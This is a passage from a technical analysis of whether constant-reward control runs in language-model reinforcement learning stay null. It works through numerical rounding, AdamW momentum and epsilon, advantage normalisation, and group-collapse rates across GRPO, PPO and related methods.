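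Gao and Gao's remedy for these lost updates has a side effect in a control run. They round at random, so that a master weight a tenth of the way from one bf16 value to the next takes the upper value a tenth of the time. Weight decay then becomes visible early. A shrinkage of 0.01% puts between 1% and 3% of the weights on the next lower value each time the program exports them. If a researcher starts the constant-reward arm from float32 master weights saved in the middle of another run, most of those weights lie between bf16 values. The exported copy will fluctuate from step to step even if the master weights stand still. (These are again calculations, not measurements.)

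### Momentum left over from an earlier reward

If the reward becomes constant partway through a run, $m$ and $v$ still contain earlier gradients, so AdamW keeps moving the weights until the momentum fades.

To see how far, let $m_0$ and $v_0$ be the averages at the moment the gradients become zero, and suppose the run has lasted long enough for the startup corrections to be negligible. The last step before the change had size $s=\eta|m_0|/\sqrt{v_0}$, ignoring $\varepsilon$. After $k$ zero gradients, the averages are $\beta_1^k m_0$ and $\beta_2^k v_0$, so the size of the step is

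$$\eta\,\frac{\beta_1^k|m_0|}{\sqrt{\beta_2^k v_0}}=s\,q^k,\qquad q=\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\approx 0.9005.$$

All these steps go in the same direction, so they add up to

$$s\,(q+q^2+q^3+\dots)=\frac{q}{1-q}\,s\approx 9.0\,s.$$

The leftover momentum therefore moves each weight by at most about nine times its last ordinary step, or slightly less when $\varepsilon$ is included. Half of this movement happens within seven steps and 99% within 44. Gao and Gao found that one step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ changed only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bf16 weights in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so nine steps' worth of movement would change about 4% of them.

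The total depends on both betas. Miahi and Belilovsky list Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 among the many large models trained with $\beta_2=0.95$ instead. Because $v$ then shrinks faster, the leftover movement rises to about 12 steps. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a larger $\beta_1$ than usual. With $\beta_1=0.99$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, the leftover movement would be about 104 steps. With $\beta_1=0.99$ and $\beta_2=0.95$, the ratio $q$ exceeds 1, so the steps would grow at first, until $\sqrt v$ fell to the size of $\varepsilon$.

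There is some evidence for both parts of this account. Two of Gao and Gao's runs on a 0.6-billion-parameter model broke down under an experimental rounding scheme. Once every group contained only wrong answers, the reward was accidentally constant and the gradient norm fell to zero. The paper doesn't report how the weights moved afterwards. Wang and colleagues cite work by Fontana and others on a closely related case, in which stored momentum keeps updating the model after clipping removes the current gradient, while the program is still training on the same batch.

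### Tiny gradients and nearly full steps

AdamW divides the average gradient by the typical size of recent gradients. If a weight receives the same gradient $g$ at every step, $\hat m=g$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}=|g|$, and the step has size

$$\eta\,\frac{|g|}{|g|+\varepsilon}.$$

With $g=10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, the step is 99% of the learning rate. A gradient a million times larger would raise it only to about 100%. In plain gradient descent the step is $\eta g$, so the same increase in the gradient would make the step a million times larger.

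Whether a gradient counts as small depends on $\varepsilon$, which varies widely between training programs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* notes that some popular code uses $10^{-5}$, while *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a large reasoning model, gives $10^{-15}$. Gradients in that model's RL training ranged from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-5}$, and most were below $10^{-14}$. The table shows the step as a share of the learning rate.

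| Constant gradient | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 9% | 99% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% | 50% | 100% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001% | 1% | 100% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | about 0 | 0.0001% | 91% |

These figures assume that the gradient always points the same way. Noise that changes sign at random partly cancels in $m$ but not in $v$, so the typical step is only about 23% of the learning rate. Steps in opposite directions also cancel, so after 1,000 steps the weight is typically about 32 learning rates from its starting value, compared with 1,000 for a constant gradient. That is still far more than one would expect from such small noise.

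A long stretch of zero gradients makes AdamW more sensitive to the next nonzero gradient, because $v$ is near zero. Suppose 1,000 zero gradients precede a single gradient much larger than $\varepsilon$. With the default betas, the next step is about 2.5 times the learning rate, and momentum from that one gradient moves the weight by a total of about 25 times the learning rate. With $\beta_2=0.95$, the total is about six times the learning rate.

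Miahi and Belilovsky calculate a more extreme case where large gradients follow 100,000 near-zero ones and the step peaks at 6.57 times the learning rate. They consider such sequences unrealistic because about 99% of the weights received nonzero gradients at every step of their RL runs. But in a constant-reward arm, long stretches with little or no gradient are normal. After one, a single batch with a faulty reward can move the weights as far as a couple of dozen ordinary steps would.

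Clipping the gradient norm, which is unrelated to clipping probability ratios, doesn't help. Many programs shrink the gradient if its norm exceeds a limit, often 1. In a model with seven billion weights, a gradient of $10^{-6}$ on each weight gives a norm of only 0.084, so a limit of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged. A limit of 0.01 would scale each weight's gradient down to about $1.2\times10^{-7}$, but AdamW would still take 92% of a full step.

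### Where a tiny gradient can come from

If an advantage is exactly zero, rounding during backpropagation can't produce a nonzero gradient from it. The gradient of the token's log-probability may be inaccurate, but multiplying any finite number by zero gives zero. If the probability ratio overflows to infinity, the product is NaN instead, which visibly ruins the run. A tiny gradient must therefore come from advantages that are not quite zero or from another term in the loss.

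When eight rewards are equal, their advantages can still be slightly nonzero because the computed mean does not always equal the reward. In float32, the closest value to 0.1 is $13{,}421{,}773\times2^{-27}$, and neighboring values are one unit apart, where a unit is $2^{-27}\approx7.5\times10^{-9}$. As the running sum grows, the gaps between representable numbers widen to two, four and then eight units, and each addition rounds to the nearest representable number. The table shows the running sum as eight copies of this value are added one after another.

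| Copies added | Computed sum, in units | Error, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,421,773 | 0 |
| 2 | 26,843,546 | 0 |
| 3 | 40,265,320 | +1 |
| 4 | 53,687,092 | 0 |
| 5 | 67,108,864 | −1 |
| 6 | 80,530,640 | +2 |
| 7 | 93,952,416 | +5 |
| 8 | 107,374,192 | +8 |

Dividing the last sum by 8 gives 13,421,774 units, which is one too many. Every reward therefore appears to be below the mean by about $7.5\times10^{-9}$. If the program measures the spread around this mean, the sample standard deviation is about $8.0\times10^{-9}$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, the value in verl's GRPO code, the advantage of each rollout is

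$$\frac{-7.45\times10^{-9}}{7.97\times10^{-9}+10^{-6}}\approx-0.0074.$$

With $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, as in *BV-Blend*, the advantage is about −0.41. Some algorithms compute the standard deviation without using the rounded mean and would return exactly zero here. The two advantages would then be −0.0075 and −0.75.

Whether the mean of identical rewards has a rounding error depends on the order in which they are added. Adding the copies in pairs, then adding the pairs, and so on gives the exact mean, because each step doubles a number and doubling is exact in binary arithmetic. Adding them one by one also gives the exact mean for four copies, but for 16 copies the mean is two units too high. PyTorch may choose a different order on different hardware. No bug report seems to describe this error in a real run, so it is known only from calculation.

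Eight advantages of −0.0074 don't cancel within the group, because all have the same sign. The program is in effect running REINFORCE without a baseline on a constant reward of −0.0074, which makes the policy drift in a random walk. The small size of the advantages gives little protection under AdamW. If an advantage of −1 would produce a gradient of $10^{-5}$ on some weight, an advantage of −0.0074 produces $7.4\times10^{-8}$, and AdamW with $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ can still take 88% of a full step.

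Dr. GRPO is safer here because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its advantage would be $-7.5\times10^{-9}$ and the gradient on the same weight would be $7.5\times10^{-14}$, far below an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$. With the $\varepsilon$ used in *MiniMax-M1*, even this gradient would produce almost a full step.

Constant rewards of 0 or 1 avoid the problem. Their sums are whole numbers, which float32 represents exactly up to about 16.8 million, so the mean is exact regardless of the order in which the rewards are added. A constant of 0.5 is safe for the same reason.

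Rounding can also make the rewards unequal, for example if the program adds several reward components in a different order for different responses. Group normalization then magnifies the difference when it divides by the standard deviation, as it does with a forgotten formatting bonus, before AdamW computes the update. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing this division improved the quality and diversity of responses in experiments with a noisy learned reward.

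In the recommender system of *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a recommendation that matched the choice of one person out of 40 could earn the same advantage as one that matched all 40. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with a different model and a control on response length, trained normally. The reward differences in both papers are real and much larger than rounding errors, but dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales both kinds of difference in the same way.

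### A KL gradient without any divergence

A k3 penalty in the loss has no effect on a token only if $x$, the reference model's probability for it divided by the policy's, is exactly 1. The program computes the two probabilities in separate passes. If those passes use different number formats or kernels (the low-level routines that do the matrix multiplications), identical weights can give different probabilities, and the penalty then produces a gradient even though the policy hasn't drifted.

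Dirhoussi and colleagues measured such a gap for another purpose. At each step of a 100-step run, they computed the log-probability of every sampled token twice from the same master weights, once in float32 and once with bf16 matrix multiplications. The two results differed by 0.076 on average over the run. The average at individual steps was as low as 0.013, and single tokens differed by up to 3.05. The gap was largest for rare tokens; at step 50 it was about 0.02 for common tokens and 0.5 to 1 for very improbable ones. When both passes used bf16, the gap was exactly zero at all 100 steps.

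They didn't apply a KL penalty to this gap, so its effect on a control run has to be calculated. Suppose the policy runs in float32 and the reference model in bf16. A gap of 0.013 makes $x$ differ from 1 by about 1.3%. With a KL weight of 0.04, the penalty pushes on the token about as hard as an advantage of 0.0005 would. For the weight with a gradient of $10^{-5}$ at an advantage of 1, this produces a gradient of about $5\times10^{-9}$, enough for a third of a full AdamW step if the push keeps the same direction. A token whose reference log-probability is 3 too high has $x\approx20$, and the penalty pushes on it about 1,500 times as hard.

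This drift probably stays small. Once the policy's real distance from the reference model exceeds the rounding gap, the penalty pulls the policy back more strongly than the rounding error in the penalty pushes it away. Running both models through the same code in the same format removes the gap, as the bf16 result shows. The researcher also has to keep the batches the same, since some kernels round differently when the batch size changes.

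### Different software for sampling and training

RL researchers have paid far more attention to a similar mismatch between the program that generates the rollouts, usually a fast inference engine such as vLLM, and the one that computes the gradients. *FP8-RL* (2026) attributes this mismatch to differences in numerical precision, kernels and how the work is split across processors. Gao and Gao measured a log-probability gap of about 0.01 per token.

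Several groups have traced training failures to the mismatch. *MiniMax-M1* reports that the main error was in the model's output layer and that computing that layer in float32 fixed it. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) attributes the mismatch to bf16 and reports that FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing, nearly eliminates it. Hugging Face explains that TRL corrects for the mismatch by default, reweighting tokens according to their probabilities in the two programs.

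Dirhoussi and colleagues found one way the mismatch hinders learning. When they trained a model to write shorter responses, using float32 for training and bf16 for sampling, it barely improved. Rounding had pushed many probability ratios outside the clip range even though the policy had hardly changed, so clipping blocked useful updates. The model learned when they set every ratio to 1.

The mismatch has no effect while the advantages are exactly zero, because the advantage multiplies everything the mismatch can distort. It also multiplies TRL's correction. If a badly rounded mean produced advantages of −0.0074, the mismatch would affect the gradient again.

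A constant-reward arm therefore can't show how much the mismatch, or rounding in general, contributes to the treatment arm. Gao and Gao trained models on zebra puzzles, logic problems about who lives in which house. With the usual rounding to bf16, accuracy peaked at 57% and then fell to 33% on average over three runs, while a run that sampled in float32 reached 69%. They attribute the collapse to rounding, which left the sampled model many steps behind the master weights. A constant-reward arm with the same rounding would have no updates to lose and would not collapse. A researcher who compared only those two arms would blame the reward for a failure that float32 sampling avoided.

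## In which training setups does a constant reward still produce a learning signal?

A constant reward has no effect under GRPO because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. Dr. GRPO and RLOO also compare rewards within a group, so they behave the same way. A constant reward may still train the model in setups that take the baseline from somewhere else or add a term to the reward. In setups that discard groups with equal rewards, a constant-reward run may never complete its first step.

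### Noise and direction

A nonzero advantage under a constant reward can move the policy in two ways. Let $w_t$ be the number that multiplies the log-probability gradient of token $a_t$, and let $s_t$ be the text before that token. If $w_t$ depends only on $s_t$, it acts like a baseline, so the updates average to zero and the policy drifts in a random walk, as it does under plain REINFORCE. If $w_t$ depends on $a_t$ or on what comes after it, the updates don't average to zero, and the policy moves in a definite direction.

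The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens within each response, which can unintentionally create such a direction. If every response has an advantage of 1, the update favours openings that lead to short answers, so responses get shorter, while an advantage of −1 makes them longer. A setup that gives equal-reward groups a nonzero advantage therefore reintroduces this length effect unless it weights all tokens equally.

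### A learned critic

PPO subtracts the prediction of its critic. If $V_t$ is the predicted reward before token $t$ and $r_t$ the reward at that token, PPO usually computes

$$\delta_t=r_t+d\,V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad A_t=\delta_t+d\ell\,\delta_{t+1}+(d\ell)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots,$$

where $d$ discounts later rewards and $\ell$ sets how far ahead the sum looks. (Most papers call them γ and λ.) If both are 1 and each response earns $c$ at its end, the critic's later predictions cancel and $A_t=c-V_t$. The advantage is zero only where the critic already predicts $c$.

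In verl, the advantages stay large even as the critic learns to predict a constant reward, because the program whitens them by subtracting their mean over the batch and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose the reward is always 1 and an untrained critic predicts 0.2 for a quarter of the tokens, 0.4 for half and 0.6 for the rest. The raw advantages are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and whitening turns them into about +1.4, 0 and −1.4. If the critic later predicts 0.999, 1 and 1.001 for the same tokens, whitening gives the same values. The advantages shrink only when the predictions are so nearly equal that the code's guard against division by zero takes effect. An error that is the same for every token doesn't affect the whitened advantages, because subtracting the mean removes it.

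With $d=\ell=1$, the update is noise, because $V_t$ depends only on the text so far. With $\ell$ below 1, the update has a consistent direction. At $\ell=0$ and $d=1$, the advantage of every token but the last is $V_{t+1}-V_t$, so PPO reinforces tokens that lead to text the critic mistakenly rates highly.

A discount $d$ below 1 makes the return from a constant reward depend on response length, with or without a critic. With $d=0.999$, a reward of 1 is discounted to about 0.61 at the first token of a 500-token response and about 0.37 at the first token of a 1,000-token one. REINFORCE++, which whitens over the batch and has neither a critic nor a group mean, gives zero advantages when $d=1$ and the constant is the same for every prompt, whereas GRPO requires equal rewards only within each group. With a lower $d$ and a positive constant, verl's version of REINFORCE++ favours short responses.

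### A fixed number as the baseline

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) replaces the group mean with a fixed baseline $b$. With $b=0$ only correct answers produce an update, and with $b=1$ only wrong ones do. A constant reward therefore produces no update if it equals $b$, but any other constant does.

| Baseline | Constant reward of 0 | Constant reward of 1 |
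|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0 | 0 |
| b = 0 | 0 | +1 |
| b = 1 | −1 | 0 |

These advantages apply when the program doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. If it did, with $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, an advantage of 1 in an equal-reward group would become one million.

In ordinary training on science questions, Rahman and colleagues found that both fixed baselines reached about the same accuracy as the group mean, whether they used 8 questions or 1,024. They had expected this because a large batch averages out much of the extra noise. They made only on-policy updates, which largely avoids clipping, and removed the division by response length. A researcher can therefore replace the group mean with a fixed baseline, see no difference in the treatment arm, and not realize that the constant-reward arm is no longer a null control.

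### Fine-tuning on rewarded samples

Instead of using a policy gradient, some methods sample responses, keep those with a positive reward, and fine-tune the model on them as if they were human-written examples. If the reward is always 1, these methods keep every response and the model learns to imitate its own output, whereas a constant reward of 0 leaves nothing to train on.

For a single small update this is the same as REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1, and the average change is zero. But such methods often make several passes over the samples, and the model then fits the accidents of that particular set. Take the policy that says "yes" with probability $p=0.8$. If eight samples contain seven "yes" and one "no", fitting them fully moves $p$ to 0.875, and the next round samples from the new policy. On average $p$ stays at 0.8, but the expected value of $p(1-p)$, a measure of how varied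 the answers are, falls by an eighth each round. After ten rounds only about 26% is left. (A real model shares its weights across thousands of prompts, so it should lose variety more slowly.)

Sampling at a temperature below 1 pushes updates in a consistent direction, because it makes likely responses even more likely to be sampled. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so a model that fits those samples moves from $p=0.8$ towards $p=0.94$.

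### Methods that replace the zero

Other researchers regard equal-reward groups as wasted computation and have designed algorithms to learn from them. A researcher cannot use these algorithms for a constant-reward arm without turning off the new component that learns from such groups.

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, introduced RL-ZVP, which uses ordinary GRPO for mixed groups and a separate rule for groups whose rewards are all equal. The rule depends on the entropy $H_{i,t}$ of the policy's next-token distribution at token $t$ of response $i$:

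$$A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\alpha H_{i,t} & \text{if all rewards are equal and positive}\\ -\alpha\big(\max_k H_{i,k}-H_{i,t}\big) & \text{if all rewards are equal and zero or negative.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, which Le and colleagues set to 0.1, and no gradient flows through the entropy. When every answer is right, RL-ZVP mostly reinforces the tokens at which the model was uncertain, which they consider the turning points of the reasoning. When every answer is wrong, it mostly penalizes the tokens at which the model was confident.

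AVSPO, the algorithm that He and colleagues propose against advantage collapse, leaves the formula for the advantage alone and changes the statistics in it. It adds $K$ invented rewards to an equal-reward group, computes the mean and standard deviation over real and invented rewards together, and updates the model only on the real responses. The invented rewards are

$$v_k=\begin{cases} r\left(1-\dfrac{k}{K+1}\right) & \text{if the shared reward } r \text{ is positive}\\[2ex] 0.1\cdot\dfrac{K-k+1}{K} & \text{if it is } 0,\end{cases}\qquad k=1,\dots,K.$$

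AVSPO adds more invented rewards as the share of equal-reward groups in the batch grows. In a constant-reward arm that share is 1, so the number of invented rewards, $K$, equals the group size. AVSPO acts only while the share is above a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and changes only when the average reward changes. The average reward is constant in this arm, so the threshold stays at 0.5 and AVSPO acts at every step.

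For eight rewards of 1, the invented rewards run from 8/9 down to 1/9 and add up to 4. The mean of all sixteen is 12/16 = 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.308, so every real response gets

$$\frac{1-0.75}{0.308}\approx+0.81.$$

For eight rewards of 0, the invented rewards range from 0.1 down to 0.0125, and the mean is about 0.028 and the standard deviation about 0.035. Every response gets an advantage of −0.81. The 0.1 in the formula barely affects the advantage because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

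The table compares the advantages, assuming for RL-ZVP a response whose most uncertain token has an entropy of 2.

| Method and token | Eight rewards of 1 | Eight rewards of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, any token | 0 | 0 |
| RL-ZVP, entropy 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| RL-ZVP, entropy 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| RL-ZVP, entropy 2 | +0.20 | 0 |
| AVSPO, any token | +0.81 | −0.81 |

These updates carry information in ordinary training because their sign depends on whether the answers were right. In a constant-reward run, the sign is the same whatever the model writes, so AVSPO amounts to REINFORCE with a constant reward of +0.81 or −0.81, which produces only noise if all tokens have equal weight. RL-ZVP with a reward of 1 also produces only noise, because the entropy at a token depends only on the text before it. With a reward of 0, RL-ZVP's penalty includes the highest entropy anywhere in the response, including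 at later tokens, so the update steers the model away from responses that contain a very uncertain token. Both published objectives first average within each response, which adds the length effect.

### Do these methods work?

Le and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. They report that RL-ZVP beat GRPO by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points on the 8-billion-parameter model, with a maximum gain of 8.6 points on a single benchmark. The gain is sensitive to $\alpha$. In tests of the smaller model on three benchmarks, GRPO averaged 46.8%, while RL-ZVP averaged 46.8% at $\alpha=0.05$, 49.9% at 0.1 and 45.8% at 0.3. About 70% of the 3.1-point gain at $\alpha=0.1$ came from AMC23, which has only 40 competition problems.

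He et al. claim that AVSPO scores roughly 4 to 6 points higher than GRPO across six Qwen2.5 models. That comparison makes AVSPO look better than it is, because GRPO made all six models worse on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter math model scored 80.2% before this training, 49.8% after GRPO and 59.3% after AVSPO. Five of the six models also scored lower after AVSPO than before it, so its gains over GRPO on this benchmark are mostly smaller losses.

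The two papers also report conflicting results on whether giving every token in a group the same advantage helps. When Le and colleagues removed entropy from their rule, so that every token got +1 in an all-correct group and −1 in an all-wrong one, the average score was 46.9%, practically the same as GRPO's. AVSPO applies nearly the same rule with somewhat smaller numbers, and He and colleagues report that it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score from 58.6% to 67.2%. The models and training data differ, which may explain the conflict, but nobody seems to have tested both rules in one setup.

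*Beyond Entropy* (2026) reports the closest experiment to a constant-reward run with such a method. It trained models only on groups whose responses all received the same reward, from which GRPO would have learned nothing. The paper's method, CPO, which replaces entropy with a token-level estimate of correctness, beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average. However, the training data included both all-correct and all-wrong groups, so the sign of the update still carried information about whether the answers were correct.

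*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a separate run that added RL-ZVP to a GRPO pipeline. Compared with the untrained models, text scores rose from 25.2 to 29.0 for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters and from 45.3 to 47.5 for one with 2 billion. These gains include whatever GRPO contributed.

The same paper compares LENS, which penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it. A constant reward of 0 marks every answer as wrong, so LENS would push the model away from its most confident responses, much as an entropy bonus does. *EchoRL* extracts training material from groups in which every answer passed the check, so a constant reward of 1 would trigger that extraction.

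### Groups of one rollout

With one rollout per prompt, there are no other rewards in the group to compare against, so the software needs a special rule. For GRPO, verl sets the mean of such a group to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, which makes the advantage practically equal to the raw reward. Since verl samples one rollout per prompt by default, a user who selects GRPO and forgets to raise the number is running REINFORCE without a baseline. A constant reward of 1 would reveal the mistake because it would produce nonzero advantages, which a constant reward of 0 would not.

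Other algorithms in the same file handle a lone rollout with reward $c$ differently.

| Algorithm in verl | Advantage of a lone rollout |
|---|---|
| GRPO | c |
| RLOO, standard version | c |
| RLOO, vectorized version | 0 |
| REINFORCE++ with a group baseline | c, then whitened over the batch |
| GRPO for pass@k | none; the program stops with an error |

The two versions of RLOO are supposed to compute the same thing, and for larger groups they do. With a constant reward, REINFORCE++ with a group baseline produces no learning signal if every group has one rollout, because whitening then removes the constant. It does produce a signal if only some groups have one rollout. Suppose a batch has 512 groups of eight rollouts, all rewards are 1, and a time limit removes seven rollouts from one group. Before whitening, the remaining rollout in that group has an advantage of 1 and all the others have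 0. If the responses are equally long, whitening raises that rollout's advantage to about 64.

A related gap affects verl's optimal token baseline, which computes a separate baseline for each position in the response. Past the end of the second-longest response in a group, only the longest response has tokens, and verl sets the baseline there to 0 by default. If the longest response has 1,200 tokens and the next has 1,000, a constant reward of 1 gives the last 200 tokens an advantage of 1 and all others an advantage of almost 0. This is noise, because which tokens get the advantage depends only on their position and the lengths of the other responses.

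### Length penalties added to the reward

Many recipes subtract a penalty from the reward when a response gets too long. The example settings in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* allow 20,480 tokens, the last 4,096 of which are a buffer. In DAPO's formula, the penalty rises linearly from 0 at the start of the buffer (16,384 tokens) to 1 at the limit.

If the researcher fixes the task reward at 1 but leaves this penalty on, a response of 16,385 tokens loses 1/4096, or about 0.0002. In a group of eight whose other responses stay below the buffer, the long response gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others get about +0.4. A response that used the whole buffer and lost a full point would get practically the same advantage. The constant-reward arm therefore trains the model to stay under 16,384 tokens, although groups with no long response still produce no learning signal.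 A KL penalty inside the reward can also produce a signal, and it can do so at any response length.

NVIDIA's example also rescales rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], which is harmless because a constant reward is still constant after rescaling.

### Filters that reject equal rewards

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards every group whose rewards are all equal and keeps sampling new prompts until the batch is full. Under a constant reward, it discards every group, so the batch stays empty.

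Training programs differ in how many times they draw new prompts when too few are usable. NVIDIA's example requires 512 usable prompts per training step, draws 1,536 at a time with 16 responses each, and allows ten attempts. With a constant reward, it would generate 245,760 responses and have no group to train on. The example in nano-verl's *Recipe*, from a fork of verl, also allows ten attempts, but setting the limit to zero or below removes it, and a constant-reward run would then generate text forever. Swift's *DAPO* describes a similar cap. A program that reaches its cap may stop with an error or continue with the groups it has, so the researcher has to check which it does.

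nano-verl allows a way around this because its filter can judge groups by accuracy instead of reward. A run could then keep groups that contain both right and wrong answers, give every response in them the same reward, and train with advantages of zero. Such an arm can run, and it selects prompts by the same rule as a treatment arm with this filter. The program must still compute accuracy separately from the reward.

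GRESO, a comparison method in Le and colleagues' work, filters prompts before sampling by predicting from each prompt's history whether its responses will again earn equal rewards. In a constant-reward arm, every prompt has a history of equal rewards, so the filter should skip more and more of them.

Other programs skip groups whose standard deviation is below a threshold and don't replace them. He and colleagues use one millionth as their cutoff for a collapsed group. A filter with this cutoff would also remove the false advantages that arise when rounding shifts the mean by a few billionths. It would not remove the signal from a forgotten formatting bonus of 0.001, which gives a standard deviation hundreds of times larger than the cutoff.

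If the loss contains a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, skipping a group removes those terms too. They would then be absent from the control but still act in the treatment arm, which has mixed groups, so the control could not be used to measure their effect. A batch with no groups left can also crash the run. verl averages the loss by dividing by the number of unmasked tokens, so a filter that masked every token would produce NaN.

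### Which setups give a null

The table assumes exact arithmetic, equal weight for all tokens, one update per batch, and no KL penalty or entropy bonus in the loss. "Noise" means that the gradients cancel on average, and "direction" means that they don't.

| Setup | Constant reward of 0 | Constant reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Dr. GRPO or RLOO, two or more rollouts per group | null | null |
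| REINFORCE++, no discount | null | null |
| REINFORCE++, with a discount | null | not null: direction, towards short responses |
| PPO, d = ℓ = 1 | not null: noise, unless the critic's predictions are all equal | same |
| PPO, d = 1, ℓ below 1 | not null: direction, from the critic's errors | same |
| Fixed baseline of 0 | null | not null: noise |
| Fixed baseline of 1 | not null: noise | null |
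| Fine-tuning on rewarded samples | cannot run | not null: noise, with a loss of variety |
| RL-ZVP | not null: direction | not null: noise |
| AVSPO | not null: noise | not null: noise |
| LENS | not null: direction | null |
| GRPO in verl, one rollout per prompt | null | not null: noise |
| Optimal token baseline in verl | null | not null: noise, in the longest response |
| GRPO with a length or KL penalty in the reward | not null: direction, once penalties differ within a group | same |
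| Dynamic sampling, filtered by reward | cannot run | cannot run |
| Dynamic sampling, filtered by accuracy | null | null |
| Threshold that skips low-variance groups | null, or cannot run if the program fails on an empty batch | same |

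## How much of an ordinary training run is already constant-reward training?

When a run rewards right answers with 1 and wrong ones with 0, all the answers in many groups get the same reward. In most published measurements, the share of such groups is between about 28% and 59%. On these groups, the treatment arm behaves like a constant-reward arm because the advantages are zero and only the other terms in the loss have an effect.

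### The probability that a group collapses

If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, then $G$ independent rollouts are all right with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The group therefore collapses with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 25% | 5.8% | 0.3% | about 0 |
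| 0.9 or 0.1 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

He et al. give this formula and note that the probability falls exponentially as the group grows. That is true for any fixed $p$ between 0 and 1, but the probability falls very slowly when $p$ is near 0 or 1. At $p=0.99$, a group of 69 still collapses half the time.

A training set contains problems of different difficulty, so its collapse rate is the average of the formula over those problems. The average reward is a poor guide to this rate. If the model solves every problem half the time, 0.8% of groups of eight collapse. If it solves half of the problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, the average reward is still 0.5, but 92% of the groups collapse. Spreading out the success rates around the same average always raises the collapse rate, so putting the average success rate into the formula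 gives only a lower bound.

Successful training can also raise the collapse rate. When a problem's success rate climbs from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance that a group of eight collapses rises from almost zero to 43%.

### Measured rates

He and colleagues define the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) of a batch as the share of its groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below one millionth:

$$\mathrm{ACR}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\sigma_j<10^{-6}\big],$$

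where $N$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation in group $j$. With rewards of 0 and 1, the smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33, so the threshold only has to allow for rounding. An ACR of 1 means that the whole batch is constant-reward training.

In 500-step training runs of six Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, the average share of constant-reward groups ranged from 28% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 45% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The paper's introduction describes these figures as shares of training batches, but its definition counts groups.

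Other researchers have counted collapsed groups in different settings. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged 16,882 steps of a standard GRPO run on the MATH dataset. In *TSPO*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) reports the share of all-wrong groups in a reasoning run with larger groups.

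| Source | Model or task | Group size | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Six Qwen2.5 models, mathematics | 8 | all equal | 28–45% |
| Yu and colleagues | MATH dataset | 8 | all equal | 59% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, search questions | 5 | all wrong | at least 40% throughout |
| *Don't Waste Mistakes* | Reasoning | 16 | all wrong | nearly 45% early, about 35% at the end |

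The last two rows leave out groups whose answers were all correct, so the total share of collapsed groups was higher than those rows show. Collapse also occurs outside mathematics and search. When He and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model on short Python tasks, the ACR was 41%.

The search experiment fits the formula reasonably well. The model was correct on 19.5% of 51,713 test attempts. If every question had that success rate, 34% of groups of five would be all wrong. The measured share during training was higher, as expected when some questions are much harder than others. The responses in those groups received the same reward because it depended only on the final answer, but they were not equally bad. In 62% of the failed test attempts, the model had retrieved the right answer before giving a wrong one.

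The formula fits the figures from He and colleagues less well. They chose training problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 30% to 50% of the time, for which the formula predicts a collapse rate of about 1% to 6%. The measured rate for this model was 40%, with 24.8% of groups all wrong and 15.2% all right. The model's success rates may have changed a lot during training, or the original estimates may have been rough. In separate tests over the first 100 steps, He and colleagues found a collapse rate of only 8% at a sampling temperature of 1, the same temperature as in the main runs. They attribute such differences to other settings. The 28–45% range is therefore better read as the result of one setup than as typical of GRPO.

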